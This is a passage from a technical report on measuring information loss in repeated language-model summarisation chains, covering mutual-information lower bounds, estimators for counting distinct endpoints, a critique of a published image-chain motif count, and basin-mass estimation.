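A matching test gives a lower bound on the mutual information between source and endpoint without a rule for grouping endpoints. A judge, who can be a person or a language model, reads an endpoint and a list of M equally likely sources and guesses which one the chain started from. The bound is calculated from the judge's accuracy using Fano's inequality.

Let e be the probability that the judge is wrong. Someone who knows the judge's guess could find out the true source in two stages. Learning whether the guess was right takes h(e) bits on average, where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If the guess was wrong, choosing among the other sources takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits more. The uncertainty that remains after the guess is therefore at most h(e) + e log₂(M − 1). The judge's guess depends on the source only through the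 endpoint, so by the data-processing inequality the endpoint carries at least as much information as the guess:

I(source; endpoint) ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e log₂(M − 1).

With 100 candidates and 60% accuracy, this gives 6.64 − 0.97 − 2.65, or about 3.0 bits. At 1% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing, it gives zero.

The formula uses the true long-run accuracy. Sixty correct answers in 100 trials are compatible with a true accuracy of about 50%, which guarantees only 2.3 bits of mutual information. Apart from this sampling error, a poor judge can only lower the result, so the test won't overstate the mutual information unless something other than the endpoint, such as the order of the list, reveals the answer.

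The inequality also limits a judge's accuracy for a given amount of mutual information. If an endpoint carries one bit about which of 100 sources it came from, no judge can identify the source more than about 28% of the time. *COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar limit for any classification task performed on a summary instead of the original. The less information the summary carries about its source, the higher the minimum error rate.

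Fano's inequality uses only the judge's first choice, so it can greatly underestimate the mutual information. Suppose the 100 sources form 50 pairs, and both sources in a pair always lead to the same endpoint, which no other source reaches. The endpoint then carries log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits about the source. The best possible judge is right half the time, and from that accuracy the inequality gives a lower bound of only 2.3 bits, because the bound must also hold when wrong guesses are spread over the whole list.

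A judge who assigns a probability to every candidate can do better. The estimate is then

log₂ M + average of log₂(probability given to the true source).

In the paired example, the judge gives each member of the right pair a probability of one half, so the estimate is 6.64 − 1 = 5.64 bits, which is the true value. Overconfidence lowers the estimate a lot. If a judge is right 60% of the time but always puts 99% on the first choice and spreads the last 1% evenly over the others, the estimate is only 1.3 bits. If the same judge puts 60% on the first choice and spreads the other 40% evenly, the estimate is 3.0 bits, the same as from Fano's inequality.

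InfoNCE, a widely used method in machine learning, extends this to a population too large to list. The judge sees the true source among M − 1 others drawn at random from the population. A function f scores how well each candidate fits the endpoint, and the estimate is the average of

log [ M e^f(true source) / Σ e^f(candidate) ],

where the sum runs over the whole list. Apart from the factor M, the expression in brackets is the probability that the scores assign to the true source. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) derives this as a lower bound on the mutual information, whatever scoring function one uses.

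No probability exceeds one, so the estimate can't exceed log M, where M is the number of candidates. With 100 candidates the ceiling is 6.64 bits, and reaching 30 bits would take about a billion. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, report a contrastive estimate on artificial data with 106 nats of mutual information. With 128 samples per training step, the estimate came to 4.85 nats, which is the ceiling, the natural logarithm of 128.

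The ceiling may matter little for settled endpoints. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021), a physics paper, accepts it because the quantities it measures are a few bits at most. If repeated summarisation leaves only a topic and an outcome, its endpoints would also carry a few bits at most. The ceiling is more of a problem for the first summaries in a chain, because they may still contain names and numbers that identify one source among millions.

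*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) estimates mutual information for ordinary summaries by comparing the probability of a summary given its own document with its average probability over all 20 documents in the set. This limits the estimate to log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. The largest Qwen and Gemma summarisers reached the limit on medical records, and even models with 3 billion parameters reached it on financial reports. The estimates could therefore identify weak summarisers but not distinguish between good ones.

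Their method also uses the probability of a summary given its document, which a language model can compute for a single step. After ten steps, the probability of the endpoint given the source is a sum over every possible sequence of intermediate texts. One could approximate this sum by running many chains from each source up to step nine and averaging the probability of the endpoint given each ninth text, but the estimate would be noisy if those texts varied much.

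Asking a language model to state probabilities in words is simpler. Woodrow and Piech (2026) tested this in *PromptNCE* on word associations, logical relations between sentences and emotion labels, where human answers supply the true values. A closed list of candidates inflated the model's probabilities, because the model had to divide all its confidence among the listed answers even when the most likely one was missing. Woodrow and Piech therefore added an "other" option. On two of the three datasets, the main obstacle was estimating how common each answer was overall. An experimenter who picks the sources avoids both problems, since the list always includes the true source and the frequencies are known in advance. The best methods reached a rank correlation of 0.78 with the true values, which is good evidence that such a judge can rank pairs by how informative they are, but weaker evidence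 that its total in bits is accurate.

### What a sample can certify

The ceiling on InfoNCE might look like a defect that a cleverer method could remove. McAllester and Stratos prove that part of the problem is unavoidable. They consider any method that takes N pairs, such as sources with their endpoints, and reports a lower bound on the mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time whatever the population. For N of 50 or more, such a method will, with probability at least 96%, report no more than

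2 ln N + 5 nats.

That is about 20 bits for 100 pairs, 27 for a thousand and 47 for a million.

Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the sources, so certifying 100 bits of it requires certifying that the sources have at least 100 bits of entropy. Suppose an experimenter draws 1,000 source texts and all of them are different. By the same calculation as in the birthday problem, a population of 100 million equally likely texts would produce this result 99.5% of the time, and its entropy is only 26.6 bits. The sample can't rule that population out, so a method that must be right for every population can't report much more than 26.6 bits, even if the texts came from a much larger one.

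An experimenter who builds the sources knows their entropy without sampling. For example, a ferry-report template with ten slots, each filled at random from sixteen equally likely names, ports or causes of delay, has exactly 40 bits. Because this entropy is known, the theorem doesn't rule out certifying most of those 40 bits as mutual information from a few hundred runs.

### Scoring sources with a language model

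The third method measures how much easier the source is to predict when the endpoint is known. A language model computes the probability of the source text, token by token, once with the endpoint in its prompt and once without it. If the probability is 2⁻²⁹⁰ with the endpoint and 2⁻³⁰⁰ without it, that source and endpoint score 10 bits. The estimate is the average score over many chains.

*On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) sets out the condition under which such an average is a lower bound, a result due to David Barber and Felix Agakov:

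I(source; endpoint) ≥ average of [log q(source | endpoint) − log p(source)].

q can be any model's probability, but p must be the true frequency of the source in the population. The bound is lower than the true mutual information by the average divergence between q and the correct probabilities, so a scoring model that uses the endpoint poorly can only lower the bound.

In practice, people usually take both terms from the language model, and then the guarantee disappears. The average becomes

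I(source; endpoint) − (model's error with the endpoint) + (model's error without it),

where each error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities. If the model is worse at predicting sources without the endpoint than with it, the estimate is too high.

Suppose all the sources are ferry reports and every chain ends in "A ferry arrived late". The mutual information is zero because the endpoint is always the same. But without the endpoint, the language model spreads its probability over recipes, contracts, poems and other texts, and with it, the model assigns more probability to texts about ferries. Every source therefore becomes more probable, and the method gives a positive estimate, which may be large.

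A better baseline is the average probability of the source given each of the N chains' endpoints, including its own. In the ferry example all the endpoints are the same, so the score is zero, as it should be. This estimate is contrastive, so it is again a lower bound on the mutual information and cannot exceed log N. He et al. average over documents instead of endpoints, but the same reasoning applies.

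Memorised sources can make the estimate too low or too high. If an article appeared many times in the scoring model's training data, the model may predict most of the text from the first sentence alone, so the endpoint appears to add little. Alternatively, the endpoint may identify the subject clearly enough for the model to reproduce the whole article, which raises the score by hundreds of bits. Neither result is good evidence about the chain. With 100 equally likely sources, endpoints can carry at most 6.64 bits on average, so a higher figure always means that the baseline is wrong. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) limited the problem by testing on scientific papers that appeared after its model's training data ended. Invented reports would also work.

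A weak scoring model can also make the estimate unreliable. He et al. found that models with 1 to 3 billion parameters could assign high probabilities to nonsensical text, and they mostly used larger models for scoring. They also replaced small negative estimates with zero. This is harmless when summaries carry several bits of information about the source, but it would bias the result upwards for endpoints that carry almost none, because it removes only the negative errors.

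McAllester and Stratos tested a version of the method that trains one model to predict a text alone and another to predict it from its partner. They estimate mutual information as the difference between the two models' cross-entropies, which they acknowledge is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The estimate was 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations. With the pairs shuffled, so that the true value was about zero, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Errors of that size are small relative to 120 bits, but they would exceed the true value if an endpoint carried only two bits of information about its source.

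Foresti, Franzese and Michiardi (2026), in *Information Estimation with Discrete Diffusion*, applied a newer estimator to summaries of news articles. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to restore masked tokens, and estimated mutual information from how its predictions for one text change when it is also given the other. To check the method, they paired each summary with its own article with some probability, and otherwise with a random one. Mutual information should then rise almost linearly with the share of true pairs, and their estimates followed this pattern more closely than those of competing methods.

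The line is straight only when there is far more than one bit to measure. With four sources that each have their own endpoint, the full information is 2 bits. If the source is replaced by a randomly drawn one in half of the pairs, the information falls to about 0.45 bits, not the 1 bit that a straight line would predict. The check still works for endpoints with so little information, but the experimenter has to calculate the expected curve.

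### Which information survives

Mutual information doesn't identify which features of the source the endpoint depends on. Suppose an experimenter writes a report of each of ten incidents in English and in French, and every chain ends in a sentence meaning "There was a delay", in the language of its source. The mutual information is one bit, all of it about language. A judge choosing among the 20 sources would be right 10% of the time instead of 5%, and a shuffled-label test with enough runs would correctly detect that the endpoints depend on their sources. But the only information about the incidents to survive would be that each involved a delay. Genre and tense can have the same effect, for example if news reports end in the past tense and instructions in the present.

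The total splits into two parts by the chain rule:

I(source; endpoint) = I(source; surface) + I(source; endpoint | surface),

where "surface" stands for labels such as language, genre and tense that one can read off the endpoint. To isolate the second part in a matching test, the experimenter can draw all the candidates from sources with the same language, genre and tense. In the bilingual example the judge then has ten candidates and is right 10% of the time, which is chance. Translating every endpoint into plain English before the judge reads it also works, provided that the translator never sees the source. Darrin and colleagues compare texts through embeddings, numerical representations that capture meaning better than grammar or fluency, but two texts on different topics would still have very different embeddings even if no name or number survived in either.

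Mutual information also does not measure whether the endpoint is accurate. In the data that Foresti and colleagues used, human raters judged how far each summary's statements followed from the article. Across the summarisation models, the average rating had a correlation of 0.74 with estimated mutual information. But the raters also penalised invented facts, which mutual information does not. Jeong and colleagues explain that scoring the source given the summary does not detect such inventions, because a false sentence added to a true summary need not make the source harder to predict. They therefore score the summary given the source, because conditioning a model on the source does not make an unsupported claim more probable.

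Their experiments also show that a summary with more information can be less useful. Their summarisers read a scientific paper in pieces and updated a summary of at most 500 tokens, which another model used to answer questions. A summariser trained only to maximise information-based scores included 63 supported claims in its final summary, against 54 for one that also learned from the answers, but it scored 50% on the questions, while the other scored 66%. Counting supported claims also doesn't measure information. Every report of a late ferry supports "A ferry arrived late", so the sentence can be accurate without identifying the ferry.

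The most direct way to measure named content is to vary it deliberately. For each report, one coin toss decides whether the ferry is called Maren or Sonja, another decides whether it carries 63 passengers or 212, and nothing else in the text changes. A judge then sees the endpoint and both versions of a detail, and chooses the version they think the source contained. With two candidates, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 1 − h(e) bits, so 90% accuracy shows that at least 0.53 bits about that detail survived, and 50% accuracy gives no evidence that anything did. Because the details are chosen by separate tosses, the sum of their lower bounds is a lower bound on the information about all of them together. In the ferry chain from the start of this report, accuracy would fall to chance for the name at the second summary and for the number of passengers at the third, even if a judge could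 still tell perfectly from the endpoint whether the source was about ferries or school budgets.

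## Counting distinct endpoints across varied sources

Running one chain from each of many varied sources and counting the different endpoints is simpler than estimating mutual information. If the endpoints fall into K classes, the class gives at most log₂ K bits of information about the source. The count gives only this upper bound, because some of the variety may be due to chance.

### When two endpoints count as the same

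Suppose five chains end in these sentences:

- A: A ferry arrived late after an engine failure, with no injuries.
- B: A ferry arrived late after an engine failure, but there were no injuries.
- C: A ferry arrived late.
- D: A train arrived late.
- E: The school is short of money.

The number of distinct endpoints depends on the rule for treating two endpoints as the same. This table's embedding-based groupings are only plausible guesses, since they vary with the embedding model.

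| Rule | Groups | Count | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | A, B, C, D, E | 5 | 2.3 |
| Mutual entailment | AB, C, D, E | 4 | 2.0 |
| Embeddings, strict threshold | ABC, D, E | 3 | 1.6 |
| Embeddings, loose threshold | ABCD, E | 2 | 1.0 |

Exact matching suits greedy decoding, where separate chains can reach identical text. It is often useless for sampled output. A hundred chains might all end by reporting a late ferry but word it in a hundred different ways. The ceiling would then be 6.6 bits, the same as if each chain had preserved the story in its own source.

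Under mutual entailment, two texts belong together only if each entails, or implies, the other. Sentence A implies C, but C does not imply A, because C mentions neither the engine nor injuries. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* to sort a language model's answers to a question by meaning. A second model judges each pair, and the procedure greedily assigns answers to classes one at a time. The judge makes mistakes, so the order can matter even though true mutual entailment is transitive. If the judge accepts A with B and B with C but rejects A with C, the classes depend on which text came first.

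With embeddings, the experimenter merges texts that lie closer together than some threshold. If the threshold is 0.2, A can be close enough to merge with B, and B with C, while A and C are 0.35 apart, so the experimenter also needs a rule for chains of near neighbours. Embeddings can also place a sentence reporting "no injuries" close to one reporting "ten injuries", because the two share a topic and nearly all their words. A threshold that works for ten-word endpoints may fail for longer ones. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, considered allowing longer descriptions and found that distances between 50-token texts were not comparable with distances between 500-token texts.

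A coarse rule for matching endpoints can hide information that the sentences still contain, so it makes sense to fix the rule before looking at the endpoints, check it by hand on a sample of pairs, and publish the count at several thresholds. A count that stays at 4 over a wide range of thresholds is much better evidence of four separate endpoints than one that falls from 30 to 2.

### The effective number of endpoints

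Even with a perfect rule for deciding whether two endpoints are the same, a raw count gives a rare endpoint as much weight as a common one. Suppose 90% of sources lead to one endpoint and the rest divide equally among ten others. The raw count is 11, which limits the mutual information between source and endpoint to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. The entropy H of the endpoints gives a tighter limit of 0.80 bits.

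The effective number of endpoints, 2^H, is the number of equally common endpoints that would have the same entropy. Here it is 1.7, much closer to the impression one gets from reading the endpoints. For the four fixed points of the eight-source example, with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits and the effective number is about 3.4. The effective number equals K when all endpoints are equally common and is smaller otherwise.

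When the summariser samples its output, the effective number is still only a ceiling, though a tighter one than the raw count.

### Endpoints that no source reached

An experiment with 100 sources can also miss endpoints. If 1% of sources lead to a particular endpoint, the probability that 100 random sources all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. If there are ten such endpoints, the experiment will miss about 3.7 of them on average. A 95% chance of finding a particular one requires 299 sources, or about 3,000 if only 0.1% of sources lead to it. The true K may therefore be larger than the observed count, so the logarithm of the observed count is not a safe upper bound.

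Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live on an island from the animals they have caught. Their estimators mostly use f₁, the number of species seen exactly once, and f₂, the number seen exactly twice. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that species seen once or twice could easily have been missed, whereas a common species is certain to turn up, so seeing it gives almost no information about the species still missing.

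The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next source will lead to a new endpoint is f₁/n, where n is the number of sources so far and f₁ is the number of endpoints reached exactly once. The estimate comes from treating one of the n chains, chosen at random, as the next one. Its endpoint is new if no other chain reached it, which has probability f₁/n.

Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, turn this into an estimate of the total number by dividing the observed count by 1 − f₁/n. The denominator estimates the share of sources that lead to endpoints already seen, which equals the share of endpoints already seen only if all endpoints are about equally common. If the missing 4% of sources lead to a thousand different endpoints, the estimate will not account for them.

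The Chao1 estimator also uses f₂. Suppose every endpoint expects λ visits, with the actual number following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chances of zero, one and two visits are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. So f₁/f₀ is about λ and f₂/f₁ about λ/2, where f₀ is the unknown number of endpoints with no visits. Eliminating λ gives

f₀ ≈ f₁² / (2f₂).

The full formula multiplies this by (n − 1)/n and adds it to the observed count. When some endpoints are more common than others, the result tends to fall below the true total, so people treat Chao1 as a lower bound. *Saved in translation* applies it to medieval literature, where many texts have left no surviving copy, and holds that a reliable lower bound is more useful than an inaccurate estimate of the total.

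Suppose 100 sources lead to ten endpoints, and the numbers of sources per endpoint are 50, 25, 12, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Observed count | 10 |
| Good–Turing total | 10.4 |
| Chao1 | 14.0 |
| Effective number, as observed | 4.2 |
| Effective number, adjusted for unseen endpoints | 4.7 |

Chao1 is sensitive to small changes in f₁ and f₂. A bias-corrected version replaces the added term with f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)) and gives 12 for the same data. This version appears in *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity*, a study of immune cells. The diversity measured there also depends on a rule for what counts as the same, in that case a rule for which cells belong to one clone.

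The last row uses an entropy estimator by Chao and Shen. It multiplies each observed share by the Good–Turing coverage, here 0.96, to allow for unseen endpoints, and then divides each endpoint's contribution to the entropy by the probability of having seen that endpoint. McCabe and colleagues tested such corrections on answers from five language models, comparing estimates from ten answers with a reference value from a hundred. On biomedical questions, the uncorrected entropy had a mean squared error of 1.64 to 2.04, depending on the model. The Chao–Shen version reduced this to between 0.96 and 1.31, and the team's own variant, which also uses the similarity between answers, reduced it to between 0.69 and 0.83. The reference value is itself an estimate and might be too low, but the uncorrected entropy is clearly an underestimate.

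All these corrections assume that the sources are a random sample from the population of interest and that endpoints seen once are real. Schmitz and Rahmann note that in genetic data many sequences seen once are probably reading errors, so researchers often remove them before counting. An entailment judge that wrongly separates two paraphrases creates false singletons in the same way, and Chao1 magnifies the error by squaring the number of singletons. In Schmitz and Rahmann's tests, simple estimators based on singletons gave accurate lower bounds for several kinds of population, but fell short when species varied widely in abundance and the sample covered only 1% to 5% of the population. It was easier to predict how many species a sample up to ten times larger would contain than to estimate the total. For summaries, 100 chains can therefore support a forecast for 1,000 chains better than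 a claim about every possible source.

### Thirty years of undercounted attractors

Research on random Boolean networks shows how wrong a count of endpoints can be. Stuart Kauffman introduced these networks in 1969 as a model of genes that switch one another on and off. Each of N nodes is either on or off, and at every step a randomly chosen rule sets its new state from the states of a few randomly chosen nodes. Every run ends in a fixed point or a cycle, for the same reason that a greedy chain of summaries does.

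Kauffman was most interested in critical networks, in which a disturbance to one node spreads on average to one other node. He equated attractors with cell types. According to the review *Random Boolean Networks* (2007), he found that the average number of attractors in critical networks with two inputs per node grows as √N, where N is the number of nodes. This would have meant that a very simple model followed the same scaling law as real organisms.

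His simulations used at most 200 random starting states per network. A later study with 1,000 starts found that the number of attractors grew in proportion to N. Samuelsson and Troein (2003), in *The Number of Attractors in Kauffman Networks*, then proved that it grows faster than any power of N. They also repeated the simulations with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 starts, using a thousand networks for each size. With 100 starts the count followed √N closely, and with more starts it grew faster. The √N law arose because the simulations used too few starting states to find many of the attractors with small basins, and larger networks had more of these attractors.

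More computing power did not eliminate undersampling. *Random maps and attractors in random Boolean networks* reports signs of it even with 100,000 starts per network. For critical networks with N nodes and one input per node, Fink and Sheldon (2023) proved in *Number of attractors in the critical Kauffman model is exponential* that the average number of attractors grows as (2/√e)ᴺ, or about 1.21ᴺ. They add that rare networks with unusually many nodes in loops dominate this average, so a typical network has far fewer attractors. Still, many attractors can be reached from only a few states, so random starts will hardly ever reach them.

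The count √N also looked like a regularity, which made it more misleading than a noisy result. An experimenter who runs 100 sources at each of several length limits could find a similarly smooth relation between length and number of endpoints that might come entirely from the choice of 100. Repeating the analysis on random subsets of 25 and 50 sources is an easy way to check. If the count is still rising steadily at 100 sources, it mostly reflects how many sources the experiment used.

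Missing endpoints distort an estimate of information much less than they distort a count. Suppose an experiment has found every endpoint except a million rare ones, which together account for 1% of sources. The true count is then thousands of times the observed count, but the missing endpoints contribute only about 0.27 bits to the entropy because so few sources lead to them. The effective number is therefore easier to estimate, and it is also more relevant to how much endpoints reveal about typical sources.

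### Twelve motifs from 700 chains

The most widely quoted count for chains of generative models comes from Hintze and colleagues (*Patterns*, December 2025). In their chains, Stable Diffusion XL draws an image from a text, and the vision-language model LLaVA describes the image in at most 50 words, without access to the earlier text. That description becomes the text for the next image. The step resembles summarisation in its tight length limit, but it also loses whatever a picture cannot show, such as a character's motives. The instruction to describe the image in "vivid, artistic terms" may well push the chain towards dramatic scenes.

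To get varied sources, Hintze and colleagues had a language model write one-sentence scenes of at most 30 words. Over 2,000 rounds, they replaced the least distinctive prompt in a pool of 100 whenever a new one was further from its neighbours. This raised the average cosine distance between a prompt's embedding and those of its ten nearest neighbours from 0.63 to 0.75, where zero means that the embeddings point in the same direction. They then ran a chain from each prompt at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.3, for a total of 700 chains, each with 100 rounds of drawing and describing.

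Texts moved away from their sources quickly. Their final cosine distance from the original prompt was about 0.85 at the lowest temperatures and nearly 0.87 at the highest. One chain began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents before a military action, passed through people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious room decorated in red. The distance between successive descriptions levelled off after about 20 steps, at around 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones, so the wording kept changing while the kind of scene became more stable.

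Hintze and colleagues grouped the final descriptions by their embeddings and reported twelve motifs, including lighthouses, city streets at night, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors, sports scenes, and food and domestic life. They call the result "visual elevator music". In a further experiment, they combined four image generators with four describing models and ran 40 chains for each pair. The chains again ended in clusters of generic images, with some variation between pairs. The describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variance in how far the text moved per step, and the image generator for 0.2%.

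The convergence is easy to see in the pictures, and nothing below disputes it. The number twelve is much less secure.

It comes from k-means clustering. The experimenter chooses a number k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It then assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. It always returns k clusters, even if the data contain none. Hintze and colleagues chose k with the elbow method, which involves plotting the total squared distance from points to their centres against k and finding the bend after which adding clusters reduces that distance only slightly.

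The method gave between 14 and 20 clusters at individual temperatures, and 12 when Hintze and colleagues pooled all 700 endpoints. They call this counterintuitive and explain it by saying that chains at different temperatures converge on largely the same motifs. But shared motifs cannot lower the count. The pool contains every endpoint from every temperature, so if one temperature has 20 distinct endpoints, the pool has at least 20, even if the other temperatures add nothing new. Because the count fell when endpoints were added, the method cannot have been counting attractors under a fixed rule for which endpoints are the same.

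Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, shows that the elbow method's plots look much alike for three clear clusters, evenly scattered points and a single bell-shaped cloud. On data with 25 true clusters, every elbow-based rule he tried failed. The chosen number of clusters, k, can also depend on the scale of the plot and the largest k tried. For the single cloud, raising that limit from 10 to 25 changed one rule's answer from 3 clusters to 21. Pooling seven temperatures multiplies the number of points by seven, which raises the whole curve and could by itself move the apparent bend.

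Better methods exist, such as a corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra cluster. It found the right number of clusters in all of Schubert's test sets that had any, and returned one cluster for both the scattered points and the single cloud. But his examples are toy data, and counting clusters is harder with 100 texts in a 384-dimensional embedding space.

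The motifs also suggest that k-means drew its boundaries at an arbitrary level of detail. Three of the twelve are formal interiors, pompous interior design and palatial interiors, which another analyst might merge, while a fourth combines natural landscapes and animals, which another analyst might split. K-means also tends to absorb a rare endpoint into the nearest large cluster. This removes the singletons that Good–Turing and Chao1 need, leaving no way to correct for unseen endpoints. The prompts are not a random sample either, since Hintze and colleagues selected them for being unusual, so the share of chains in each motif describes only this set of prompts.

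Some motifs may not be attractors. Hintze and colleagues report that a chain run for 1,000 steps appeared to keep reproducing the image it had reached after 100, but they did not study this systematically, and they also mention that chains occasionally move from one motif to another. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, a news release about the study, Hintze describes the motifs as very stable once reached but says that chains can leave them over a thousand images. One chain switched to a different generic motif after several hundred loops. Any count of the motifs therefore applies to chains of 100 steps.

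Even if the count of twelve were right, it would be little evidence of whether the source matters. If the twelve motifs were equally common, an endpoint could provide up to 3.6 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify one of 100 prompts, but it would provide none if each chain ended in a random motif.

The study used the same 100 prompts as sources at all seven temperatures, which provides most of what a test would need. One could label all 700 endpoints with a single rule and count how often a prompt reaches the same motif at two different temperatures. That gives 21 pairs of temperatures for each prompt, or 2,100 comparisons. If twelve motifs were equally common and the prompt had no influence, about 8% of the pairs would agree. Shuffling the prompts separately within each temperature would show how much agreement to expect by chance when the motifs are not equally common. The article reports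 no such comparison, although its code, prompts and images are online.

Agreement well above chance would show that the prompt influences the endpoint. A lack of agreement would be harder to interpret, because changing the temperature changes the summariser, and a prompt might reliably lead to one motif at 0.3 and another at 1.1. Running each prompt several times at one temperature would test whether the prompt influences the endpoint at that temperature.

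### How few endpoints would chance produce?

A small number of endpoints can seem to need an explanation, such as a strong preference for lighthouses. The random-map model shows that it may not. Take n possible texts and give each one a successor chosen completely at random from all n, with no regard to content. Then follow the chains. Romero and Zertuche, in *The Asymptotic Number of Attractors in the Random Map Model*, cite a result by Kruskal from 1954 for the average number of attractors when n is large:

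½(ln 2n + γ),

where γ is about 0.58. For n = 10¹⁰⁰ this is roughly 116. Romero and Zertuche show that the variance is about equal to the average, so most such maps have between 95 and 137 attractors. For the 10¹⁵⁰ possible texts of thirty tokens, the average is still only 173. Since the number grows with the logarithm of n, squaring the number of texts merely doubles the number of attractors, near enough.

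An experiment with 100 sources would find far fewer than 116, because the basins are very unequal. The first chain always finds a new attractor. The second finds another only if it runs into its own path before it runs into the first chain's path, and for large n this has probability 1/3. For the i-th chain the probability is 1/(2i − 1). The expected number of attractors after 100 chains is therefore

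1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/199 ≈ 3.3.

If summarisation acted as a random map on n possible texts, all 100 sources would end in the same attractor about 9% of the time. Yet hardly any random map has only one attractor. *Components and Cycles of Random Mappings* (2022) gives the probability as about √(π/2n), or 10⁻⁵⁰ for n = 10¹⁰⁰. So when 100 varied sources share one endpoint, the map may well have a hundred other attractors that the experiment never reached.

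Against this baseline, 14 to 20 endpoints from 100 prompts would be many. The comparison is loose, because k-means clusters are not attractors and the image chains involve sampling, whereas a random map is deterministic. But it does undermine the inference from "few endpoints" to "a preference for certain content". Chance determines which texts become attractors in a random map, and a second map would have different ones. Evidence of a preference has to come from the content of the endpoints, for example if several independently trained models all end in lighthouses.

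The random map is a poor description of a summariser in other ways. It sends two nearly identical ferry reports to unrelated texts, while a summariser usually gives them similar summaries. By the same reasoning as in the birthday problem, a random-map chain on 10¹⁰⁰ texts also takes around 10⁵⁰ steps to repeat a text. Greedy paraphrase chains repeat within a few steps, and the image chains reached recognisable motifs within 100. Chance can therefore explain a small number of endpoints, but not how quickly the chains reach them. That speed requires a summariser that keeps mapping many different texts to few.

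## Mapping which sources lead to which endpoint

Two summarisers can have the same four endpoints and still differ greatly in where their sources end up. One might divide the sources evenly among the four, while the other sends 97% of them to a single sentence. A map of the basins records how many sources lead to each endpoint. If the experimenter also edits the sources, the map can show which of their features affect which endpoint they reach.

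### Basin mass from a sample of sources

An attractor's basin mass is the share of a stated population of sources that ends there. Physicists call the same kind of quantity basin stability, a measure Peter Menck and colleagues introduced in 2013. It is the probability that a system returns to an attractor after a random and possibly large disturbance, and researchers have used it to study power grids, among other things. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) describe how to estimate it in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*. They draw N starting states at random from a stated distribution, run the system from each until it is clear where it settles, and divide the number that settle in the attractor by N.

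For summaries, the starting states are the sources. Each one either ends in the attractor or does not, so the estimate has the error of a binomial proportion:

standard error = √(S(1 − S)/N),

where S is the basin mass. If 20 of 100 sources end in "A ferry arrived late", the estimate is 20% with a standard error of 4 points, so the true share probably lies between 12% and 28%. The length of the texts does not appear in the formula. Sources of 1,000 words therefore require no larger sample than sources of 20 words, although their chains may take longer to settle. The method can ignore the enormous number of possible texts because it estimates only the size of a basin, without tracing its boundaries.

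Small basins require much larger samples than large ones for the same relative error. A standard error of one-tenth of the basin mass requires 400 sources for a 20% basin and 9,900 for a 1% basin.

The estimate applies only to the population that the sources came from. Suppose repeated summarisation reduces 60% of news reports and 10% of recipes to "There was a problem". The basin mass of that sentence is 35% in an even mix of the two genres and 55% in a collection that is 90% news. If experimenters publish the share for each genre, readers can calculate the basin mass for their own mix.

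The map of which sources lead to which endpoint needs to be redone for each new prompt. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found that the same model's outputs could settle, cycle or keep wandering, depending only on what the prompt told it to do with the text.

Near the boundary between two basins, a tiny change can decide the outcome. In greedy decoding, rounding differences between machines can be enough when two tokens are almost equally probable, because they can change which token ranks first. Schultz and colleagues tested the effect of rounding by simulating a driven pendulum, whose basins have fractal boundaries, at several numerical precisions. Some of the 50 starting states they tried ended in different attractors at different precisions. With 1,000 starting states, though, the estimated share of each basin mostly stayed within one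 standard error.

Rounding had a larger effect in their second system, where every neighbourhood of a point in one basin also contains points from the others. It shifted the estimates there by up to 50%. Schultz and colleagues suggest running the whole estimate at two precisions and comparing the shift with the sampling error. The same check works for a language model run on one's own hardware.

### Membership as a probability

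When a summariser samples its output, a chain from source x ends in endpoint class k with some probability pₖ(x). *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) defines basins in noisy systems in two ways, using either the probability that the attractor eventually absorbs the system or the average fraction of a fixed time horizon that the system spends there. The second definition still makes sense if no attractor holds a chain forever. For example, if chains from a ferry report spend an average of 45 of their 50 steps at sentences about a late ferry, the report belongs to that basin to a degree of 0.9.

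The basin mass is now the average of pₖ(x) over the population. Estimating it takes no more runs than before, because one run from each of 100 sources still gives a standard error of 4 percentage points for a 20% basin. The error can be larger if the 100 runs come from fewer sources. For example, if the source completely determines the endpoint, five runs from each of 20 sources give a standard error of 9 points, because repeating a source adds no information.

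However, basin masses from one run per source, like a count of endpoints, cannot separate the influence of the source from chance. If half of all chains end in class A and half in class B, half of the sources may always lead to A and the rest always to B, or every source may lead to each class half the time.

Replicates can tell these cases apart. The experimenter compares how often two runs from one source end in the same class with how often runs from two different sources do:

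agreement within sources = average over sources of Σₖ pₖ(x)²

agreement between sources = Σₖ mₖ²,

where mₖ is the basin mass of class k and the sources are independent draws from a large population. The difference between the two is the variance of pₖ(x) across sources, added up over the classes. It is zero only if every source has the same probabilities. In the example, agreement within sources is 100% if the source decides the endpoint and 50% if chance does, while agreement between sources is 50% either way. If half of the sources lead to A three times in four and the others lead to B three times in four, the figures are 62.5% and 50%.

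### A measured stochastic floor

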